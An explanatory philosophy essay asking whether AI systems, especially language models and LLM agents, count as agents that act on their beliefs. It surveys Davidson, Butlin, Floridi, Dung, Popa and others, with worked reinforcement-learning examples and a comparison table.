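# Do advanced AI systems have agency, and do they act on their beliefs?

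## What does it mean to act on a belief?

In philosophy, an agent is a being that can act, and agency is that capacity or its exercise. Healthy adult humans are undisputed examples. Infants, insects, companies and computer programs are harder cases. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now sell some of their products as "agents", and people routinely describe these programs as deciding, wanting and trying. Philosophers disagree about whether such descriptions are ever literally true. Much of the disagreement concerns belief, because on the most widely held theory of action, people's beliefs about the world guide their actions.

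### Reasons and causes

Someone gets up from her desk, walks to the kitchen and opens a cupboard. She wants coffee and believes it is in the cupboard, and together the desire and the belief explain what she does. She would stay at her desk if she didn't want coffee, and she wouldn't know where to go if she had no belief about where it was. If she wanted coffee just as much but thought it was in the fridge, she would go to the fridge instead. Her belief explains the walk even if somebody finished the coffee last night, because she acts on what she believes, whether or not it is true.

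Donald Davidson gave the best-known formulation of this pattern in a 1963 essay, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). On his account, someone who does something for a reason has a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind and believes that what they are doing is of that kind. Davidson calls this pair the primary reason. Pro attitudes include desires, moral views, social conventions and passing fancies, and even a man's lifelong yen to drink a can of paint, which he has never thought worth doing. In the coffee case, the pro attitude is towards doing whatever will get her coffee, and the belief is that opening this cupboard will do so.

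What a person believes also determines what they do on purpose. Davidson gives the example of someone who flips a switch to turn on the light and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. He counts this as one action with several descriptions. Wanting light is the person's reason for flipping the switch but not for alerting the prowler, because they don't know they are doing that. The action is therefore intentional under the first description and unintentional under the second.

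As Hong Yu Wong explains in *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, author of *Intention* (1957), held that what makes an action intentional is that the agent could say, from her own point of view, why she did it. The agent doesn't need to have prepared her answer, which can be as simple as "to get some coffee."

Anscombe and Davidson agree that intentional action is the basic notion and that acting intentionally is acting for a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry calls this the standard conception of action. The standard *theory* adds that the reason causes the action, which Anscombe did not accept. On this theory, an event is an intentional action when the right mental states, such as a belief and a desire, cause it in the right way.

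Davidson argued that a reason someone acts on must be a cause of the action, because a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. Suppose our coffee drinker's phone is ringing in the kitchen. She wants coffee, she also wants to answer the phone, and she goes to the kitchen. Either reason would make the walk sensible, but she may have gone only for the phone. Listing her beliefs and desires doesn't tell us which reason she acted on. For that we have to say that she went because she wanted to answer the phone, and Davidson argued that this "because" is causal. Most philosophers of action have followed him, though many now think that intentions are separate states, in addition to beliefs and desires.

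The discussion of AI that follows depends on the difference between having a reason and acting on it. A program might behave exactly as a believer would, and might even contain something that deserves to be called a belief, without that belief having any effect on its behavior.

### The climber

By 1973 Davidson had come to think that his own theory was incomplete. One problem is that a person can want something, believe that a certain step is the best way to get it, and still not act, because they never connect the desire with the belief. People fail in the same way to draw conclusions from things they already believe.

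A more serious problem is that a belief and a desire can cause the movement they would justify without that movement being an action. In Davidson's example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that he could be rid of them by loosening his hold. This thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen. The belief and desire that would have given him a reason to let go caused him to let go, but he did not choose to do it or do it intentionally.

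Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. The chain can also go wrong outside the body. In a case Davidson takes from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at his victim and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the victim to death. David Armstrong replied to this kind of case that the events have to follow roughly the route the killer had in mind. Davidson was unsure whether this reply works for the pigs, and he thought the climber's case insurmountable, because there the chain goes wrong between the attitudes and the movement. Giving the climber a further desire, to loosen his hold, doesn't solve the problem, because that desire might unnerve him too. Davidson wrote that he "despair[ed] of spelling out" how attitudes must cause an action if they are to be the agent's reasons for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, later defenders of the causal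 theory have offered several solutions, and most of these defenders consider the problem serious.

A belief is a state that represents how things are and that can, together with goals, guide what its owner does. To act on a belief is to *do* something because one represents the world in a certain way, where a different representation would, given the same goals, have led to a different act. The climber's case shows why the definition requires an act as well as behaviour that depends on the belief. If he had believed that his companion was safely tied to the rock, he would presumably have stayed calm and held on. His behaviour therefore depended on his belief, but he did not act on it, because the slipping of his hands was not something he did.

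Intuitively, the coffee drinker's belief guides her actions in a way that the climber's does not. Because of it, she goes to a particular cupboard, and if the cupboard is empty, she revises the belief and looks elsewhere. The climber's thought affects him as a loud noise would. Turning this intuition into a test for machines is much harder.

### Whether it acts, and which doings are its own

The climber is clearly an agent, but it is unclear whether this loosening was something he did. This is an instance of what Wong calls the problem of action, which is how to distinguish behaviour that exercises a system's agency from behaviour that merely happens to the system. For humans, he contrasts raising a hand in greeting with having it rise because a magnetic pulse has stimulated the brain.

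He sets beside it the problem of agenthood, which is whether the system can act at all. Philosophers of action have mostly skipped this, since they were writing about healthy adults. Elisabeth Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, makes a related complaint, that a philosopher who takes human intentional action as the starting point will find it difficult to give a positive account of simpler forms of agency. With AI the problem of agenthood has to come first, Wong argues, because if a system cannot act then none of its behaviour is action. It is easy enough to draw an active/passive line for a computer, say between an output that results from learning and an output that results from a faulty circuit. Drawing the line does not show that the learned output is active in any substantial sense. (The two problems are not wholly separate, as he grants. To judge whether something is an agent one needs some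 idea of which of its doings would count as actions.)

Wong finds two camps in the existing literature and thinks neither has justified its view. Sceptics dismiss talk of AI doing things as a manner of speaking, like saying that volcanoes destroy villages or detergent cleans stains. Believers take AI agency for granted. His main example is the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who define AI as the study of agents that receive percepts from their environment and perform actions, but do not defend the premise that such systems are agents. He observes that AI researchers tend to be much more careful about whether a machine is intelligent or understands anything.

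Wong distinguishes two approaches to identifying agents. The architectural approach starts from clear cases of agents, asks what inner organisation makes them agents, and looks for that organisation elsewhere. Theories that take this approach differ widely on what the crucial feature is. For Anscombe and Davidson it is the faculty of reason; for some physiologists it is central control of the body as opposed to local reflex; for one school of biologists it is being alive. The behavioural approach relies only on watching a system and interacting with it, as a field biologist would with an unknown species. One example is Alan Turing's imitation game, which a machine passes if a person conversing with it by text cannot tell it from a human. Another is Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the strategy of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

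Architectural accounts tend to be chauvinistic, ruling out systems whose internal structure is unlike ours without showing that agency requires a structure like ours. Behavioural accounts tend to ascribe agency too freely. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed viewers geometric shapes in motion, and the viewers readily described the shapes as agents. Wong thinks the behavioural approach also has a deeper problem. If investigators discovered that nothing inside a system could plausibly support agency, we would surely stop calling it an agent, however well it had behaved. He concludes that judging whether any AI system is an agent requires both architectural and behavioural evidence. That seems right, since someone watching the climber could not tell whether he had let go on purpose or lost his grip.

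### Language models and the agents built from them

Most of the current argument concerns large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. An LLM is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers run the network on enormous amounts of text and adjust the weights to make it better at predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Further training shapes the predictions into useful answers. For ChatGPT, this included reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of the outputs provide a reward and training strengthens the tendencies that lead to it.

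After training, an LLM's weights normally stay fixed, so they are the same in every conversation. When a user types a question, the network computes layers of numbers called activations, which depend on the input, and ends with a probability for each possible next token. The software selects one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. If an LLM has something like a standing belief that Paris is the capital of France, the weights must somehow store it. If that belief plays a part in answering a particular question, we would look for its effect in the activations.

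Many recent models produce a chain of thought, which is text that works through the problem step by step, before they answer. Each new token becomes part of the input for the next, so this text can influence the answer, but it may not accurately describe what produced the answer. People can also be wrong about why they acted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1977 review by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson of experiments in which participants sincerely gave reasons for their behaviour that could not have been their actual reasons.

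An LLM agent is an LLM that runs in a loop with tools, memory and a task. Suppose the task is to find last year's sales total. The model outputs a command to open a certain folder, and the surrounding software carries it out and adds the list of files to the model's input. The model then outputs a command to open one of the files, and the loop continues until it outputs a figure. From the outside, this looks much like fetching coffee. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Hamza Faisal, 2026) relays a press account of a November 2026 update from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to that account, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a human about a working week.

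Wong's two approaches give different results for such systems. On behaviour, he cites experiments from 2024 in which people judged GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for actual humans. On architecture, researchers can inspect every weight and activation, which no physiologist can do with a brain. But Wong says they understand how developers train these models much better than how the training produces the abilities they observe.

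### Two positions and three questions

The cautious position is a family of views that either deny that present AI systems have agency of their own or decline to ascribe it to them. The generous position ascribes agency to AI systems that meet certain conditions, which many already do. Some, but not all, of its defenders also ascribe beliefs to these systems. Defenders of both positions argue for them, unlike the camps Wong complains of.

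*Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal 2026) summarises a May 2026 symposium where speakers disagreed about what agency requires. Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre objected that people assign AI systems their goals, whereas an agent in the philosophical sense pursues ends of its own. Xabier Barandiaran argued that living organisms actively maintain themselves, so some outcomes matter to them, whereas current AI does not maintain itself in this way. Anandi Hattiangadi held that LLMs have no beliefs, desires or intentions and only reproduce statistical patterns in language. Dominic Martin took a less demanding view, on which agency comes in degrees and requires an ability to represent aspects of the world, some motivational states such as goals or preferences, and a capacity to act in light of both.

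These speakers were partly answering different questions: whether the system is an agent, whether it has beliefs, and whether its beliefs guide what it does. In an ordinary adult the answer to all three is yes, which makes them easy to confuse, but the answers can differ. Barandiaran and his colleagues count bacteria as agents and ascribe no mental representations to them, so on their view there can be agency without belief. A belief can also fail to guide behaviour. The coffee drinker may know that her flatmate moved the coffee last week and still open the old cupboard out of habit. Guidance is the most demanding of the three because it requires beliefs and because, on the standard theory, a system whose beliefs and desires guide its behaviour in the right way is thereby an agent.

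The LLM agent that opens the correct folder might do so because it represents the sales figures as being there. Or it might produce the command only because, in the training text, commands of that form tend to follow requests of that form. Watching it open the folder isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. An experimenter would have to keep the task the same, change what the model represents about the file's location, and see whether it opens a different folder. Even then, the representation might cause the action in the wrong way, as in the climber example. A clear positive result would count against Hattiangadi's argument, which rests on the absence of beliefs. It would not count against Barandiaran's, because he could accept the result and point out that the system still does nothing to keep itself in existence.

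## How little does it take to be an agent?

Computer scientists usually require much less of an agent than Barandiaran does. In a textbook passage quoted in *Social Agency for Artifacts* (Symons and Abumusab, 2024), David Poole and Alan Mackworth define an agent as something that acts in an environment. Their examples include worms, dogs, thermostats, aeroplanes, companies and countries. Russell and Norvig's definition, in terms of percepts and actions, is about as easy to satisfy. A thermostat meets it, since its percept is the room's temperature and its action is switching the boiler on or off.

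Russell and Norvig add that people expect more of a computer agent than of an ordinary program. It should operate autonomously, persist over a long period, adapt to change, and create and pursue goals. A *rational* agent also acts to achieve the best outcome or, under uncertainty, the best expected outcome. But these traits mark a more capable agent, and something can receive percepts and produce outputs without them. Such a broad definition is useful to engineers, who can describe a thermostat, a chess program and a robot in the same vocabulary. It is less useful for deciding whether a machine acts at all, because it relies on the word "action" without explaining it. Symons and Abumusab make this objection and point out that an action is more than a reflex or a link in a causal chain.

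### Agency at a level of abstraction

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, give three conditions for being an agent, none of which mentions action. An agent must be interactive, so it responds to a stimulus by changing its state. It must be autonomous, so it can also change state without a stimulus. And it must be adaptable, so it can change the rules by which it changes state. An ordinary thermostat is interactive but not adaptable, so it is not an agent.

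Whether a system meets the conditions depends on what Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction, the set of features that someone chooses to observe. In Floridi's example, a wine taster looks at some features and a buyer at others, such as the maker, the vintage and the price.

A thermostat might record when a household gets up and turn the heating on half an hour earlier. A resident who can see only the clock and the temperature notices that the heating used to come on at seven and now comes on at six. At her level of abstraction, the thermostat's rule has changed. An engineer who can also see its memory finds that it still averages the last ten wake-up times and subtracts thirty minutes, and that only a stored number has changed. The thermostat is therefore adaptable at the resident's level but not at the engineer's, and both descriptions are correct. Similarly, a user who corrects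 an LLM in conversation sees its way of answering change, while an engineer sees the same fixed weights applied to a longer text.

This result is odd if being an agent is a plain fact about a thing, but Floridi and Sanders wanted a concept for computer ethics. They hoped to discuss the good and evil that software does without first settling whether it has a mind, an approach they call "mind-less morality". They propose setting a threshold on the observable features. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. They accept that their approach makes many more things count as agents, and as moral agents.

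Floridi later applied the idea to language models in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), arguing that systems like ChatGPT can act successfully without intelligence, although the two used to go together. In his view, they process text extremely well without any understanding or cognitive ability. He thinks they do more than parrot their training text, because they restructure it and produce something new. As evidence that they lack intelligence, he cites failures such as making up information and missing elementary inferences. For example, one model gave a silly answer when asked for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter.

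Errors of that kind only weakly support such a general claim, because developers can remove them, and Floridi himself remarks that most do not last. The summary of a later lecture, Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, makes the claim without relying on errors, saying that AI systems solve problems and shape outcomes effectively, but without understanding, intention or genuine reasoning. Striano, in *Can artificial agents act?*, replies that whether solving problems already amounts to intelligence probably depends on how one defines intelligence. In any case, Floridi readily grants that AI systems have agency but is sceptical that they have minds, so on his account they act, but not on beliefs.

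### How reward can give a system a goal

Floridi and Sanders require that an agent be able to change its rules, but the change needn't be an improvement. Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that this leaves out something essential, because agents pursue goals and can do so well or badly. A glacier interacts with its surroundings but isn't supposed to achieve anything. A heart can succeed or fail at its function of pumping blood, but it isn't an agent either. Butlin therefore looks for what distinguishes having a goal from merely having a function.

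Butlin starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske, who held that action is behaviour governed by thought. Suppose a system has an internal state that correlates with some feature of its environment. On Dretske's theory, an output that this state produces is an action if the system learned to respond to the state in that way partly *because* the state correlates with the feature. Butlin's example is a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view, and because pecking then brings palatable food, a connection forms between the state and the pecking. Dretske would say that the state has come to represent red pellets, and even that the bird believes they are there.

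Dretske's learning requirement excludes thermostats, whose internal states correlate with temperature because a manufacturer designed them to. Daniel Dennett objected that it is unclear why learning should matter, since evolution or design can set up the same connection. Butlin offers a partial answer, that an agent should have some independence from the information its designers put into it. He mostly accepts the requirement, but objects that the theory still counts too many things as agents.

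AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, sorts images into a thousand categories. Its engineers used supervised learning, in which a program compares the network's output for each image with the correct label and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. After enough training, a certain pattern of activation correlates with pictures of pandas and causes the output "panda", and it causes that output because of the correlation. AlexNet therefore satisfies Dretske's conditions. But Butlin says it pursues nothing, and few people would call it an agent.

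He contrasts it with DQN, a network that learned in 2015 to play Atari video games at a human level. DQN receives the pixels on the screen and outputs joystick moves, and its reward is the change in the score. This is reinforcement learning. Unlike in supervised learning, no one tells DQN which move was correct, and each move affects what appears on the screen next, whereas AlexNet's label for one picture has no effect on which picture follows. To score well, DQN has to learn to make moves that lead to situations where it can score later, even when those moves earn nothing now.

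It does this by a method called Q-learning. The system keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward it can expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. After each action it adjusts the estimate:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × (R + γ × Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

R is the reward just received, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new state. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, and α sets the size of each adjustment. The expression in the outer brackets is the temporal difference error, the difference between the old estimate and one based on more information.

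In a simple game, the player can either grab a coin, which earns 1 point and ends the game, or pick up a key, which earns nothing but opens a door. Opening the door earns 10 points and ends the game. Every estimate starts at 0, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. The first time the system picks up the key, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so nothing changes. It then opens the door, where the error is 10, and its estimate for opening the door rises to 5. When it picks up the key again in the next game, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and its estimate for picking up the key rises to 2.25. The estimate for the coin can never exceed 1, so the system will prefer the key from now on, even though picking it up earns no points.

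Butlin calls behaviour instrumental when a system produces an output because of what the output makes possible later. On his "instrumental view", something is an agent if and only if it produces some outputs selectively in response to inputs, through a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value. The process must use information about how outputs affect later inputs, and its function must be to promote some form of feedback over a whole episode. Training gives functions to internal features of both AlexNet and DQN, much as natural selection gives functions to hearts. But we can explain the whole system's outputs by what they contribute to later reward only in DQN's case, and Butlin counts this as having a goal.

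### History and language models

On Butlin's view, whether a system is an agent depends on its past. DQN is still an agent after engineers stop training it and fix its weights, because its moves still result from the right kind of learning. If someone then records DQN's moves and uses supervised learning to train a second network to copy them, the copy may play just as well, but Butlin denies that it is an agent, because nothing in its training was sensitive to what the moves were good for. He similarly accepts that "swampman", an exact replica of an adult human that forms by chance in a swamp, would not be an agent straight away.

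Many readers will find this hard to believe, because if the copy ended up with exactly the same weights as DQN, no one could tell the two apart by inspection or experiment. Butlin accepts this because he thinks goals, like biological functions, need a basis in history. He also argues that theories based only on present causes have trouble distinguishing AlexNet from DQN, because neither does much reasoning before it produces an output.

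In 2022 he concluded from the same principle that a language model trained only to predict text is not an agent, because its guesses during training have no effect on the text that comes next. It therefore cannot learn to choose a word for what that word will make possible later. Running the finished model on its own output, as a chatbot does, doesn't change how it learned.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback makes the case harder. If each token is an output, the model's outputs become part of its later inputs and the reward arrives at the end, as with the key and the door. But one could also treat the whole answer as a single output, which gets a score and doesn't affect the next question. Training then resembles a "multi-armed bandit" problem, named after slot machines, in which a system learns which lever pays best but pulling a lever never changes its situation. Butlin says that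 systems for solving bandit problems are not generally agents, but his definition doesn't determine which description of the chatbot to use.

The difficulty disappears when developers use reinforcement learning to train a model on long tasks with tools. In these tasks, the model's choice of which folder to open determines what input it receives next, and the reward depends on the whole sequence. An LLM agent trained this way satisfies Butlin's conditions on either description.

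### Looking ahead

A Q-learner stores how much reward tends to follow picking up the key, and doesn't need to store what the key does. Other reinforcement learning systems learn a model of the environment and search forward through it. Butlin's example is the algorithm R-Max, which keeps one table of the states that each action is likely to lead to and another of the reward in each state. Before acting, it works out the total reward of every sequence of actions up to a fixed number of steps, then takes the first step of the best one. In the game above, such a system would compare the coin, worth 1, with the key followed by the door, worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and pick up the key.

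The two systems behave differently after a reward changes. Suppose the experimenter places each system at the door, with the key in hand, and opening the door no longer gives a reward. The forward searcher changes one entry in its reward table and takes the coin at the start of the next game. The Q-learner lowers its estimate for opening the door, but its estimate for picking up the key stays high until it picks up the key again, so it goes for the key again in the next game. Psychologists use experiments of this kind, called outcome devaluation, to test whether an animal is acting out of habit.

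For this reason, Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, says that systems that search forward through a model are capable of something that "may reasonably be called action for reasons". They represent facts that count in favour of an action, given their goals, and choose the action on that basis. If the table had a different entry for what the key opens, the system would choose differently while still pursuing points. This comes close to the definition of acting on a belief, if a table entry can be a belief.

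*Agency as a functional kind* (Davoody Beni, 2026) goes further and makes this sort of modelling the essence of agency. A functional kind is a group of things that belong together because of what they do, whatever they are made of. Davoody Beni looks for the one property that explains what the members of the kind have in common, as having 79 protons explains why samples of gold share a colour and a melting point. He proposes that agents share the ability to make counterfactual models, which represent what would happen if they took one action or another. He intends the definition to cover both natural and artificial agents.

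Butlin and Davoody Beni would disagree about some simple cases. The Q-learner in the key game is an agent for Butlin but would not be for Davoody Beni, because it has no model of what its actions would lead to. A program that plans with a model its programmers supplied represents the outcomes of its possible actions, but it fails Butlin's test if it learns nothing. Butlin regards forward search as one way of being sensitive to instrumental value, and passing credit back from a reward to the steps that led to it as another. To side with Davoody Beni, one would have to think that the habitual system differs from forward search in kind and not just in flexibility.

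### Five dimensions

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Leonard Dung treats most of these conditions as measures of agency rather than choosing between them. They measure how much agency a system has, and what kind, along five dimensions.

Goal-directedness is the most basic. In its minimal form, it means that a system aims for certain states in many kinds of situation and maintains them when something disturbs it. Dung adopts Dennett's test, under which a system has a goal if ascribing the goal helps to predict, understand or control its behaviour. We can sometimes understand a chess program better by saying that it wants to capture the queen, whereas saying that a pocket calculator wants to get the sum right tells us nothing new about it. A higher level of goal-directedness requires the kind of control that the forward searcher has and the Q-learner lacks.

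Autonomy is the ability to function without intentional intervention by others. ChatGPT has little autonomy because it does nothing until it receives a prompt, and systems that rely more on learning than on built-in knowledge have more. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without an intermediary. A model that only produces text for people to act on lacks it, a program that plays video games has a little, and a robot that works unassisted has a lot. Planning begins with a learned sensitivity to instrumental value, an idea Dung takes from Butlin, and increases the further ahead the system can plan.

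The last dimension, intentionality, is the ability to act for reasons. Dung thinks forward search alone isn't enough, since the human brain also calculates movements in ways the person can't reflect on or experience. He suggests that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them. The beliefs must be separable from its motives, combine with one another and change in response to evidence. Dung leaves open whether there are less sophisticated ways of acting for reasons.

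A system without minimal goal-directedness is not an agent, whatever its scores on the other dimensions of agency. Dung says that one system has more agency than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Often neither system meets this condition. For example, a person with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, scores below a cat on efficacy but far above it on intentionality.

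Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, take a similar approach with seven capacities, including representation, decision-making and learning from the difference between expected and actual outcomes. They see little reason to deny that a robot vacuum cleaner is an agent if it learns a map of the room and turns itself on to check for dust, so long as we remember how limited its agency is. They reach the same conclusion about a sponge larva, which swims towards light and finds a place to settle.

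Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, including Butlin, require much more for what they call "robust agency" in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024). At a minimum, a system must set and pursue goals by means of beliefs, desires and intentions. More demanding forms also require the ability to reflect on those states and assess them rationally. They argue that robust agency may be enough, even without consciousness, to make a system's interests matter morally for its own sake. No one draws that conclusion about thermostats, so it matters which kind of agency people mean when they call an AI system an agent.

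### The accounts applied

The table below applies the definitions to five systems. Some of the verdicts are the authors' own. For example, Poole and Mackworth list thermostats as agents, and Butlin says AlexNet is not one. The other verdicts follow from the definitions, though some are more debatable than others. The chess engine is an old-fashioned one that searches ahead using rules and evaluations its programmers wrote.

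| System | Poole and Mackworth | Floridi and Sanders | Butlin | Davoody Beni | Dung |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat with a fixed setting | Agent | Not an agent; its rule never changes | Not an agent; it learns nothing | Not an agent | Borderline; it keeps a room at one temperature |
| Image classifier, after training | Agent, if giving a label is acting | Not an agent; its rule is fixed | Not an agent; its training ignores the effects of its outputs | Not an agent | Not an agent; there is no state it seeks out |
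| Chess engine | Agent | Not an agent unless it learns from its games | Not an agent; it plans but has not learned | Agent | Agent with minimal goal-directedness |
| Chatbot | Agent | Depends on the level of abstraction | Not an agent if trained only on prediction; disputable after human feedback | Depends on whether it models the effects of its replies | Goal-directed, with no autonomy or efficacy |
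| LLM agent | Agent | Agent at its user's level | Agent if reinforcement learning trained it on long tasks | Depends on whether it models the results of its commands | Goal-directed, with some autonomy and efficacy; intentionality open |

The LLM agent does well on every account, though some accounts add a condition. Putting a chatbot in a loop with tools changes its score on Dung's dimensions because it can now continue without new prompts and alter files. On Butlin's view, the loop alone makes no difference, and two LLM agents running in identical software could differ in agency because their developers trained them differently.

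### Do these accounts let in too much?

The weaker definitions may make agency trivial. Chai and Railton point out that a motion-sensitive light switch has the most basic form of agency on their scheme, though we don't think of it as having much agency. It qualifies because it starts one of a fixed set of responses to a stimulus. If light switches qualify, we learn almost nothing about an LLM by hearing that it qualifies too. The definition also doesn't help with the problem of action from the previous section, because it counts everything the system does in response to its surroundings as an action.

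Dung, like Symons and Abumusab, replies that agency comes in degrees. A low bar is harmless if we also say how far above it a system is, and in what respects. Symons and Abumusab criticise what they call threshold accounts, which use a demanding test, such as acting for reasons, to separate agents from non-agents. Such accounts have trouble classifying infants, chimpanzees and people with some cognitive disabilities, who plainly do things on purpose. A single threshold also hides differences between domains. A self-driving car may handle a motorway very well but have almost no grasp of the social side of driving, such as how close it may come to a crowded pavement to let an ambulance pass, which differs between Lisbon and San Francisco.

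Symons and Abumusab conclude that chatbots are minimal *social* agents. A chatbot takes part in conversations as a distinguishable participant, and it adjusts its replies under rules of its own and the norms of the exchange. They take this to meet a version of Barandiaran's conditions that does not require life. Anyone who holds that only agents can converse, and that chatbots are not agents, would have to say that nobody ever really chats with a chatbot, which Symons and Abumusab find implausible. But "conversation" can be as loose a word as "agent", so we can agree that people chat with chatbots without agreeing that a chatbot does anything in the sense that a person does.

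Their practical argument has a similar weakness. They say that after a crash involving a car on autopilot, we have to separate the car's decisions from the driver's to know whom to blame, so we need to recognise degrees of agency in the car. Investigators do need to know whether the software or the driver applied the brakes, and why, but they could find this out without deciding whether the software's braking was an action, just as they can blame a burst tyre without calling it an agent. Dung is more cautious about what usefulness proves. He recommends his dimensions largely because they are useful, and says we can treat this as evidence about the nature of agency or simply as a reason to use the concept.

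Someone could also agree that agency comes in degrees and still think that present AI systems have none. Fluency in French comes in degrees, yet a recording of a French speech has no fluency. Dung, too, needs a threshold below which a system has no agency, and he sets it at minimal goal-directedness. This makes the thermostat a hard case for him. It keeps a room at twenty degrees when someone opens a window, but whether it helps to describe this as pursuing a goal seems to depend on how much the person describing it already knows about thermostats.

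Butlin's condition answers the charge of triviality better than an appeal to degrees does. It excludes thermostats, hearts and image classifiers because none of them has learned to do one thing for the sake of another, and it doesn't require language or deliberation. Its drawback is that, of two identical systems, one can count as an agent and the other not, because their histories differ. A system can also meet the condition when someone else chooses what it learns to pursue. DQN, for example, plays for a high score because its engineers made the score its reward.

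## Is an AI system's agency borrowed from people?

If DQN's engineers had rewarded it for losing, it would have learned to lose. One could therefore say that the goal of scoring points belongs to the engineers and that DQN only carries it out. Elena Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), uses this idea to argue that AI agency always depends on human agency.

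### Popa's argument

Popa does not deny that AI systems are agents. She thinks that some of them have agency in a minimal sense, and she defends this against philosophers who regard them as mere artefacts. What they lack, in her view, is agency independent of ours. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The autonomy that matters for agency is the ability to identify and pursue goals in an environment. It isn't enough to run without a human at the controls.
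2. An AI system's overall goals come from the people who design it. If it sets goals for itself, these are sub-goals that help it achieve the ones in its design.
3. Even a minimal agent must act according to some goal or norm.
4. In an AI system, people supply that goal or norm.
5. An AI system's agency therefore depends on human agency.
6. Since only people set the goals, only people are morally responsible for what the system does.

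The third step comes from a 2009 paper by Barandiaran and two colleagues, who say that a minimal agent is distinct from its environment, acts in it on its own, and does so according to a goal or norm. Popa prefers this definition to Floridi and Sanders's, which leaves out goals.

Popa's main example is a program that uses machine learning to monitor a patient's mental health. It learns to recognise warning signs from what the patient enters, because nobody has given it a complete list. When the signs are ambiguous, it overestimates the risk of self-harm and advises the patient accordingly. The program might work out for itself that it should suggest a helpline, but this is a sub-goal. Overestimating the risk makes sense if the overall goal is to get vulnerable people to seek help, and the designers chose that goal. Popa says that the workings of the software alone cannot explain this policy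 of overestimating risk.

She contrasts this with animals. A beetle can't represent survival and reproduction as its goals, but it has those goals as a living thing. Artificial organisms would be different even if they could reproduce. They might reproduce, for example, because researchers had found it cheaper than building each generation from scratch.

The argument depends heavily on the second step. Popa supports it with a 2019 review by Ezenkwu and Starkey, who found that most approaches to machine autonomy did not demonstrate that a system could identify its own goals. This is evidence about the systems of that time, but it doesn't show that any goal a machine sets for itself must be a sub-goal of its design.

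Popa's view is close to that of the computer ethicist Deborah Johnson. According to Popa, Johnson argued against Floridi and Sanders that a moral assessment of artificial systems must consider that people design them and that they work in a social setting. Johnson therefore calls these systems "moral entities" and denies that they are moral agents. In later work with Mario Verdicchio, she describes agency as shared by designers, users and the system. The system contributes causal agency, while the humans contribute intentional agency and always bear the responsibility. Popa agrees about responsibility but is more willing to say that an AI system performs actions.

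### Borrowed meaning

Philosophers make a similar claim about meaning. The word "coffee" on a shopping list is about coffee only because people use it that way. Philosophers call the property of being about something "intentionality", which is broader than having intentions. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Searle holds that words have only derived intentionality, which they get from the intrinsic intentionality of the mind or brain. Searle thinks that computers, too, have only derived intentionality.

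Popa doesn't need this claim, because her notion of minimal agency requires no mental representations. But someone who accepts both claims will doubt that an AI system ever acts on a belief. Suppose an LLM agent opens a folder because one of its states represents the sales figures as being there. If the state has that meaning only because of us, and the goal of finding the figures is also ours, then our beliefs and desires, not the agent's, can seem to explain why it opened the folder.

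The 2026 conference paper *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* accepts that the meaning comes from people and uses this to explain how AI systems can represent things. (Metasemantics is the study of what gives a word or a state its meaning.) The usual approach relies on history, as Butlin's account of goals does. For instance, a state represents flies if evolution or training selected it for carrying information about flies. The paper instead proposes "deployment functions". A system has the function of doing whatever people design, deploy or use it to do, and the function of each part is whatever it does to contribute to this.

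Suppose a company deploys a chatbot to answer geography questions, and one of the network's states helps by carrying information about which cities are in France. On this account, the state has the function of carrying that information, even if developers trained the network only to predict text. If the state becomes active for Brussels, it misrepresents Brussels as being in France.

Hurshman (2024) argued that the parts of a neural network can't get functions from anyone's intentions, since engineers don't know what the parts do. The conference paper replies with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form tiny plates that resist fracture. The Romans wanted durable concrete and knew nothing about the plates, but forming them was still the minerals' function. The paper also argues that its approach suits researchers who study the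 insides of AI models, because they usually want to know how a part helps or hinders the job people now use the model for.

If this is right, derived meaning can still be real meaning. A map gets its meaning from the people who make and use it, but a wrong map can still lead a walker astray. More strangely, a model's internal state could change its meaning when a new company deploys the model for a new purpose, even though nothing inside the model has changed.

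### Agency as something people grant

"Agent" can also mean someone who acts for another person, as an estate agent acts for a client. The information-systems researcher Pär Ågerfalk describes AI in a similar way, as having agency on behalf of others. This description fits a program that books flights for a customer, but it doesn't show that the program has no agency of its own. An estate agent who sells someone else's house is also an agent in the philosophical sense, because she decides whom to phone and what to tell them, and she can resign.

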